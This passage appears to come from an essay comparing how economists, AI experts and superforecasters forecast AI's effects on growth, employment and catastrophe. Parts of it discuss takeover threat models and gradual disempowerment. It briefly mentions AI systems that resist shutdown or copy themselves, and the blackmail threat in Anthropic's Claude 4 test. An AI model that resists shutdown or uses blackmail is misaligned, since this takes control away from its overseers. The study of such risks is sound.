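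An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and respondents were reminded that regulation or difficulty fitting AI into a business could delay its use. This separates respondents' views on AI's capabilities from their views on its economic effects.

The survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and offered prizes for the best written reasons. Even so, only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted gave usable responses, or about 2.5%. The rate was lower still at AI companies, where roughly 2,200 invitations produced 27 respondents. Engineers who expect the economy to double every few years and famous economists who find the subject overblown may both have been unwilling to give up a working day for $800. The economists who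 answered were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, with little effect on the results, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences.

The table shows the median forecasts of the two expert groups. Growth is the average annual rate over the five years leading up to the date.

| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
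| Growth by 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth by 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Growth by 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth by 2050, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60% |
| Labour-force participation in 2050, rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment in 2050, rapid AI progress | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050, rapid AI progress | 45% | 40% |
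| Median household income in 2050, rapid AI progress | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists and AI experts expect the same growth up to 2030 and similar progress in AI. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and the average AI expert gave 62%. So the economists' forecast of ordinary growth does not rest on a belief that AI will stall.

Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. Their 2.5% forecast is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2%.

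If AI progresses rapidly, the groups' growth forecasts diverge, mostly after 2030. The economists forecast 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years, and the AI experts forecast 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. American growth during the boom of 1951 to 1973 falls between the two, at an average of 4.06% a year. The median superforecaster predicted 4.0% and the median member of the public 4.5%. The 1.8-point difference between economists and AI experts is large by the standards of economic policy, but far smaller than the gap in Cunningham's collection.

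Yet both groups gave the same median forecast for growth in total factor productivity in that rapid-progress world, 2.5% a year. The AI experts may expect much of their extra growth to come from building enormous numbers of robots and data centres, which would raise output without raising productivity as economists measure it. They may also be less used to thinking about total factor productivity than economists are.

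### Fewer people working, but not many unemployed

The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and both groups expect it to fall to about 55% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Part of the fall is due to an ageing population. The median economist expects 59.2% even if AI progresses slowly, so about 4.2 points of the fall are attributable to faster AI. Among some 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

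The unemployment forecasts are lower than Amodei's warning of 10–20%, but they leave out people who have given up looking for work. In the AI experts' median forecasts for 2050, 54% of adults are in the labour force and 8% of those are unemployed. Combining these medians suggests that roughly 50% of all adults would be working, down from about 60% in early 2025. The share would be about the same if participation stayed at 62% and unemployment rose to 20%, the top of Amodei's range.

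The surveyed AI experts therefore expect a loss of work about as large as Amodei's upper figure implies, but by 2050 rather than within five years, and only if progress is rapid. Part of that loss would come from ageing. By the economists' median forecasts, about 52% of adults would be in work, so the two groups barely disagree on the total number of jobs.

AI specialists and economists disagree a little more about which jobs AI will affect. Amodei's warning was about office workers, but the median economist expects white-collar jobs to still make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, as they do now, even if AI progresses rapidly. AI experts expect 18% and superforecasters 16%. Economists expect a steeper fall in blue-collar work, from about 13% to 8%, perhaps because the rapid scenario includes capable robots.

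Karger and colleagues also asked which occupations would grow by 2030. The economists' answers were unrelated to a standard set of ratings of how exposed occupations are to language models. This is weak evidence, because each respondent ranked only ten occupations. But it fits the economists' other answers, in which AI's capabilities are only one of several factors that determine how many people work in an occupation.

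### How much would it help to know what AI will be able to do?

Karger and colleagues analysed why the forecasts vary. Their analysis comes close to showing how economists' forecasts would change if an infallible engineer told them today which scenario will come true, although the study did not ask that question directly.

For growth up to 2030, each economist gave a middle estimate, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They did this once for what they expect overall and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers. They then used each economist's two curves and the probability she gave to rapid progress to work out her implied curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

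Now imagine drawing a scenario at random, using the economists' own probabilities, then drawing an economist, and then drawing a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. If you do this many times, the growth rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, which is a useful measure of spread because it divides into parts that add up to the whole:

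V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

Y is growth, R is the scenario, I is the individual economist, E is an average and V is a variance. Within a scenario, the first term measures how unsure each economist is about growth, and the second measures how much economists disagree about it. The third measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split the third term into each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur and the economists' disagreement about it, which gives four parts.

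| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Disagreement about capability matters so little because most of the economists don't think capability will change growth much by 2030. Their median growth forecast is 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, so an economist who moves ten percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid should raise her forecast by only 0.07 percentage points. But when they all assume rapid progress, they still differ a good deal about growth. A quarter expect 2.9% or less, and another quarter expect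 4.5% or more.

Learning the scenario from an infallible engineer would remove only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts on average (the sum of the last two rows). If they learned that progress would be rapid, the standard deviation of their forecasts would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 points.

AI experts disagree about AI's effects too. In their forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI capability accounts for 62% of the variance, compared with 40% for economists. Disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for less than 1% in both groups. The AI experts agree with each other less than economists do, which we might not expect if knowing about AI let people predict its effect on jobs.

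These results describe what the respondents believe. If they are wrong that capability matters so little for growth, the engineer's information would be far more useful than their answers suggest.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had concluded the opposite, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote this passage to dispute it.

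He has a good case for the published forecasts he was comparing. Korinek and Suh assume that AI will eventually do everything, while Acemoglu assumes that it will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Two economists with identical views about markets could get very different growth rates from those assumptions. But Acemoglu's 4.6% is only partly a claim about AI. It combines a judgement about the technology, that AI could affect 20% of tasks, with a judgement that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those.

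The survey's method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two invented forecasters who both expect growth of a little over 2% in ordinary circumstances. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and thinks it would bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 6%. In this example, disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3%. Cunningham's conclusion holds for people who think advanced AI would transform growth, but few of the real respondents thought so.

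However, some features of the survey favour Karger and colleagues' conclusion. Each scenario bundles together research, programming, creative work and robots. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers AI that only just fits the description as well as AI far beyond it. Two people who assume rapid progress may therefore picture different machines, and the analysis then counts their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

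They also capped growth rates at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. This is sensible, but it gives less weight to forecasts of explosive growth. They also had to drop respondents whose answers were mathematically inconsistent, including about a fifth of the AI experts on the question about growth by 2030.

The table of variances covers only economists, so it can't explain why economists differ from AI experts. When the researchers combined the two groups, the result was almost the same. Disagreement about effects accounted for 15.5% of the variance, and disagreement about capability accounted for 0.4%.

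Better evidence about the gap between professions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys experts every month. In February 2026 it put a shorter version of the same questions to a different sample, which included separate groups of 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance and the median economist 20%, but the computer scientists expected it to have larger effects. Under rapid progress, they forecast 5.5% growth and 50% participation by 2050, while the economists forecast 4.0% and 55%.

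These computer scientists were, if anything, more doubtful than the economists about how fast AI would improve. So their higher growth forecasts must have another cause, such as different expectations of how quickly firms would adopt AI, or a more vivid picture of what "rapid" means.

The panel's economists also gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% among the economists in Karger and colleagues' own survey, but their median forecast for growth by 2030 was still 2.5%. The two samples contain different people, and the panel answered at the end of the other survey's run, when AI had improved further. Still, we'd expect this result if economists' views about AI have little influence on their views about growth.

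### Why the best-known insiders expect so much more

The median AI expert expects 2.5% growth by 2030, while the insiders on Cunningham's chart expect AI to add anything from several percentage points to 30. The gap is partly due to using the median, which doesn't show how widely the experts' forecasts vary. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the surveyed AI experts expected growth of 10% or more by 2050, and another quarter expected 3.1% or less. The middle half of the economists fell between 3.0% and 4.5%. Some people who work on AI therefore share the insiders' view, but they are a minority.

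People with that view are also more likely to become known for it. Cunningham's chart draws on documents that argue for a forecast at length, and an engineer who expects 3% growth has little reason to write one. The survey may have the opposite bias, because it reached few people at AI companies and nearly half of its AI expert group were policy researchers.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may have lowered respondents' forecasts by showing charts of past growth next to the questions, which respondents may have followed too closely. However, people who look at a century of steady growth before forecasting will usually do better than people who don't, unless AI breaks the pattern. Karger and colleagues also suggest that some insiders expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario, in which case even the forecasts that assume that scenario don't describe the future those insiders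 expect.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents with the highest growth forecasts raised different issues from the rest. They expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh ageing, politics and every other obstacle to growth. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, wondering whether it would include activity in outer space and whether the United States would still exist.

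Famous economists are as scarce in the survey as famous engineers. The researchers invited every Nobel laureate in economics and every member of the Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel, but only two of the 69 economists in the survey came from the well-known group. The Clark Center has also asked the panel whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report that most panellists agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were unsure of its size. This is much vaguer than Acemoglu's estimate and suggests that his confidence in a small effect is not typical of leading economists.

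### Arguments that change nobody's mind

Technologists and economists have argued about growth for years without getting closer to agreement. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive growth. A sceptic who took part in that debate writes in the Asterisk essay that both sides are still using the same arguments about bottlenecks, diffusion and the limits of intelligence.

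Rewarding people for understanding each other's views doesn't seem to bring their forecasts closer together. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 25% chance. The participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other side would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, and the AI experts' median was still 25%.

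The essayist's explanation is that the arguments are weak, meaning they give people little reason to change their minds. For example, a recent economic model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers will probably believe whichever result follows from the assumptions they already held. The essayist admits that the explanation is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition.

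People can respond sensibly to an argument and still not converge. The superforecaster's probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19, and the AI expert's 25% to odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both hear new evidence and agree that it is twice as likely to turn up in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Each should then double their odds, which moves the superforecaster to about 10% and the AI expert to 40%. The AI expert's odds are still more than six times as high. Only evidence strong enough to push both close to 0% or 100% would bring their probabilities together.

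The essayist thinks the two sides still disagree because they started with different beliefs, drawn from a lifetime of evidence that was almost never directly about AI. This fits the economists in the survey, who defended their forecasts by citing electricity and personal computers.

If the essayist is right, an AI specialist's understanding of AI is a weak reason to trust their growth forecast. The forecast would rest mostly on a general sense of how fast the world can change, and engineers have no special expertise in that. An economist's general sense at least draws on past technologies and the growth that followed them.

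The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from the survey whether AI experts or economists are more accurate about 2030, but the evidence may be slow to arrive. Individual forecasts differ enough to allow that comparison, but the two groups' median forecasts for growth are identical. Their medians for a scenario of rapid AI progress are only 0.4 percentage points apart, and an ordinary recession could change growth by more than that.

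## Who expects a catastrophe from AI, and how far do the disciplines differ?

The 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about explosive growth was mainly about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October and asked participants about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

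A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so humanity would count as extinct even if a few thousand people survived on remote islands. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives these medians for disasters caused by AI:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
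| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, and 200 times for 2030. The factor of 200 is shaky, because people handle tiny probabilities badly. Members of the public gave estimates roughly a million times lower when the organisers asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, but the organisers didn't run the same test on them.

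Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

Both groups also gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold.

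### Who took part, and what they were paid for

The tournament's organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks or on long-run risks in general. The tournament had no separate group of economists, sociologists or organisation theorists, so it compares AI specialists with skilled generalists rather than with social scientists.

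It isn't clear how much the AI experts knew about building AI. The organisers say the experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. But Alexander reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the people he dealt with. McCluskey met only a fraction of the participants, so both accounts could be accurate.

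The experts may also have been unusually worried about AI from the start. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI researchers who dismiss the subject are unlikely to spend months on a tournament about human extinction. Of the experts who did sign up, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

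Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because many of them will be dead by then. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The hope is that participants who expect the others to think carefully will do the same in order to predict their answers. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

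Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other participants' forecasts well, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole, but this group had only five people. Superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so the scores may partly reflect how well participants know each other.

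Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show whether the AI experts or the superforecasters had the better forecast. The AI experts' median implied a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' a 99.62% chance. Somebody who began evenly split between the two forecasts should therefore move only to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters after 78 years. Accuracy on nearer-term questions doesn't show whom to believe either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that it had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

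### Months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments only later, when many were already tired. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

The groups agreed about many things. Alexander points out that their forecasts of global warming were almost the same and their forecasts of natural plagues were close, because both groups had past data to work from. They disagreed about events with no precedent. Even on AI, they gave similar forecasts of how well models would do on three standard tests by 2030, so the superforecasters weren't simply expecting progress to stop.

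The teams' written arguments give some idea of what divided them. Worried participants expected advanced AI to have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and thought it would need to succeed only once to cause a disaster. They listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods. Sceptics answered that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by going after them, and the rest of humanity would fight back. These arguments are about disease, warfare and geography, where knowing how to train a neural network is not much help.

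After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as much as that would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after such a system exists.

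That comparison is flawed because the original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one was about "human extinction" in general. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes had already been 1%, so the apparent fourfold rise may have arisen partly because participants counted nuclear wars and pandemics the second time.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose 22 participants because they disagreed, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

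The two sides looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Neither side moved far towards the other during the project.

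But the sides were much closer about the very long run. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought AI could go badly wrong, but they expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and people to have more time to adjust, and they wanted more evidence before believing in an unprecedented disaster. Someone who has trained large models may have better grounds than a superforecaster for an opinion about when powerful AI will arrive, but no discipline has special authority on how to weigh the evidence for such a disaster.

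### Asking AI researchers in larger numbers

Surveys have reached thousands of AI experts, compared with about 30 in the tournament. AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

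This looks close to the tournament experts' 3%, but the AI Impacts question also covers a future in which humans all survive but have no power. The estimates also vary widely. Roughly 40% of the researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster.

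Another result from the 2023 edition is a reason to be careful with these numbers. Researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Others, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave an even chance by 2116. The second date was 69 years later, though it shouldn't have been later at all, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do all tasks can do all occupations.

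Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. Perhaps the word "occupation" made researchers picture the whole job of a surgeon or a judge, including the parts that no list of tasks covers. These respondents knew a great deal about AI, yet their answers still depended on the wording. Their estimates of extinction are probably no more reliable.

Sociologists of science at University College London object to asking AI researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

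Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Of the researchers, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large as the risks, and 9% thought the risks were larger.

O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3.4% as a corrective to talk of superintelligence and extinction. It does counter the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a person can have only one biggest worry. A researcher who is certain that AI will fill the internet with lies, and who sees a 5% chance that it will end humanity, might well write "misinformation" as her biggest worry and still report the 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

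The count also depends on how the categories are defined. Answers about alignment and control, meaning keeping AI systems consistent with human values and under human direction, made up another 4.0%. Adding answers about advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, since some answers fell under several categories. At 12%, the group would be slightly larger than malicious use but far short of a majority.

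About half of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable, and they were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). All these answers date from mid-2024, when AI models were much weaker, and only 7.6% of the people invited took part.

O'Donovan and colleagues also see support for the idea, from MacKenzie's certainty trough, that people closest to a technology are less sure about it. Their survey shows that researchers worry about many different things, but each researcher could still be quite certain of their own view. The survey also didn't compare researchers who build models with people one step removed from the work.

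### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field ran a much smaller survey to find out why AI experts disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people and 111 responded. Most were academics, and the rest included engineers in industry and a handful of AI safety researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and they tend to think others have overstated the danger. The rest see it as an agent that will try to preserve itself.

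The clusters are loose. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think that a 1% chance of disaster deserves attention and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

Field also tested whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because an AI that is turned off can't achieve anything. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving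 AI, compared with 41% of the others.

He suggests that some scepticism may come from not having read the arguments. This is a reasonable guess, and it supports the idea that expertise is fractionated even within AI, since someone can be excellent at training models without having studied how one might escape control. But people could just as easily read the literature because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated had a magnitude of only 0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

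Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He gave each respondent a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages' effects weren't statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but months of debate in the tournament hadn't changed opinions much either.

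### What economists and sociologists have argued

None of these surveys reports separate results for economists, sociologists or organisation theorists. Individual social scientists have published their views on catastrophe, which shows how they reason but not how many of their colleagues agree.

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He doesn't try to estimate that risk and can leave it to others, so his claim is a conditional one of the kind Ballantyne counts as staying within one's own field.

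A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the reasoning works. Set the value of being dead at zero and the value of life at today's level of consumption at 6. Now suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer, with a one-off probability *p* of killing them all. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × (value of life at ten times today's consumption) > 6

Suppose the value of life at consumption c is 6 + ln c, where today's consumption is 1. A tenfold rise in consumption then raises that value from 6 to about 8.3, and the society should accept any risk up to 28%. But the benefit of extra consumption may shrink faster than that. If the value is 7 − 1/c, it is still 6 today, but a tenfold rise in consumption raises it only to 6.9, and the limit falls to 13%. This value can never exceed 7, so a society with these preferences should never accept a risk above about 14%, however fast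 the economy grows.

Jones finds this sensitivity in a fuller model, and he adds that medical advances would raise the acceptable risk. If AI also doubled people's lifespans, the more cautious society in the example should accept a risk of up to 57%, because it would be trading the chance of death for more years alive.

The calculation is only as reliable as the probability entered into it. The hypothetical societies should take the gamble at either the tournament AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the follow-up study's 20% would be too high for the cautious society. The method also adds up the preferences of people alive today as if they were making a single choice, although a company that releases a dangerous system has not asked anyone's permission. It also ignores the people who would never be born.

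The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject the question. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, researchers should study who gains power from the new technology and how societies adapt to it, as they adapted to the older ones.

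Comparing AI to markets, bureaucracies and print sounds like the "tool" side of Field's survey, but nobody can turn off a market or a bureaucracy, and both have done enormous harm. The comparison is also a claim about what AI systems are, and engineers have some expertise on that question. Companies now train models to pursue goals over many steps without supervision, which print never did. If such systems keep improving, they could be both a cultural technology and an agent, and the history of bureaucracies would then be useful but not enough for judging their risks.

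### A sudden loss of control

The argument for a sudden takeover has several steps, and judging them requires different kinds of knowledge. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. His argument concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own strategic situation. His estimates are in the list of forecasts that Hadshar compares with the tournament's.

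| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI research |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Economics, international politics |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | AI safety research |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | AI research, security, the study of organisations |

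Multiplying these probabilities gives 13.5%. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought damage on this scale would become irreversible a little more than a third of the time. Whether it does depends on armies, epidemics and governments.

Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the final figure. If an economist convinced Carlsmith that companies had little reason to deploy these systems, and he halved the 80%, the result would change as much as if an engineer persuaded him to halve the 40%. AI specialists know most about two of the steps and share expertise on a third step with other disciplines, so their views on those steps deserve serious attention, but they have no special authority over the final figure.

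Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to disaster can give too low an estimate of the overall risk, because there may be other routes that nobody has written down. It can also give too high an estimate, because a person who doubts every step a little may still give each one a fairly high probability out of politeness.

The most common practical objection to predictions of an AI catastrophe is that people would switch the system off. AI researchers can test whether a model would resist, but someone also has to notice the problem and be willing to act. By then a bank or an army might depend on the system, and the person with authority to stop it might be the one who has to explain the losses. Scholars of industrial accidents know more about such situations than most engineers do.

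Another objection is that there is hardly any direct evidence for the argument. The blackmail threat in Anthropic's test of Claude 4 doesn't show that a model would spend years seeking power, or that it would succeed. Believers answer that anyone who waits for direct evidence may get it too late. That could be true, but people could say the same about many disasters that never happen.

### A slow loss of influence

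People could also lose control without any takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. A company needs customers and staff, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. If AI systems replace most of those people, governments may keep elections and laws but lose one of their main reasons to pay attention to citizens.

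For example, suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated. Then AI systems take over much of the work, and most of the revenue comes from a few companies that own data centres. Neglecting schools now puts less of the government's revenue at risk than annoying those companies does. The companies can also use their money to influence elections and the news, which makes it harder for voters to change the rules. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Although Amodei is an engineer, he makes this type of argument when he fears that democracy will weaken if ordinary people lose their economic leverage.

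The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and the weakening of economic and political institutions, gradually leave society less able to recover. Eventually a shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that doesn't require a collapse, in which people lose their say in an economy that could be booming.

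Surveys differ on whether humanity could suffer a catastrophe without mass deaths. The tournament counted only deaths, so a world in which eight billion people lived comfortably but had no influence would not have qualified. It would have qualified in the AI Impacts survey if the loss of influence was severe and permanent. Somebody who thought sudden takeover impossible and slow disempowerment likely could therefore answer 0% to the tournament's question and 30% to the survey's.

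The argument for a slow catastrophe depends less on engineering and more on political science, history and economics. AI specialists can judge whether machines will be able to replace nearly all workers, including officials and soldiers, but they have no special knowledge of why governments listen to their citizens. Social scientists have long studied that question, though never in a country that didn't need its people's labour.

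Economists can object that people who lose their wages need not lose their income or power. They might own shares in the companies or tax them through their governments, and they would still be the customers for whom the machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that property and voting rights depend on institutions that may stop protecting those rights. But this part of the argument is about politics, and they need to show why voters would fail to act while they still had the power to do so. A slower process would give people more chances to notice and reverse it.

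It's also hard to say what would count against the theory. A fall in workers' share of output would fit it, but would also fit several harmless explanations. A small loss of influence this year doesn't show that the loss will continue until it can't be undone.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, because their governments can live on revenue that needs few workers. Several are autocracies that spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, a country's institutions at the time the money arrives could matter more than the technology. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a state that doesn't need people to staff its police and army, as oil states still do.

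## Why can a correct judgement about an AI system be wrong about an economy?

An AI specialist who correctly predicts what a model will do still has to work out how much that adds to the whole economy. Economists usually start from a result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When one part of an economy becomes more productive, total productivity rises by roughly the size of that gain multiplied by the part's share of the economy. Adding this up over all the parts gives

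gain in total productivity ≈ Σ (share of the economy × productivity gain)

Copywriters, for example, make up about 0.17% of American workers, according to AI Frontiers. Suppose copywriting's share of the economy was also 0.17%, and a model doubled every copywriter's output. American productivity would then rise by about 0.17%. An engineer who correctly predicted the model's ability would still be wrong to expect an economic boom from it.

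*The simple macroeconomics of AI* uses a version of this theorem, in which the gain is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving in their cost. Acemoglu thinks AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find 23% of those worth automating, which gives a share of 4.6%. He averaged the results of two experiments, on professional writing and customer support, and got a reduction in labour costs of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.

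0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

A draft from April 2024 gave a figure of 0.71%, then lowered it to less than 0.55% because some tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, have no objective measure of success from which an AI system could learn.

Suppose Acemoglu was far too cautious, and AI will affect half of all tasks and cut their cost by 40%. The table changes each input separately, then both together.

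| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving on those tasks | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
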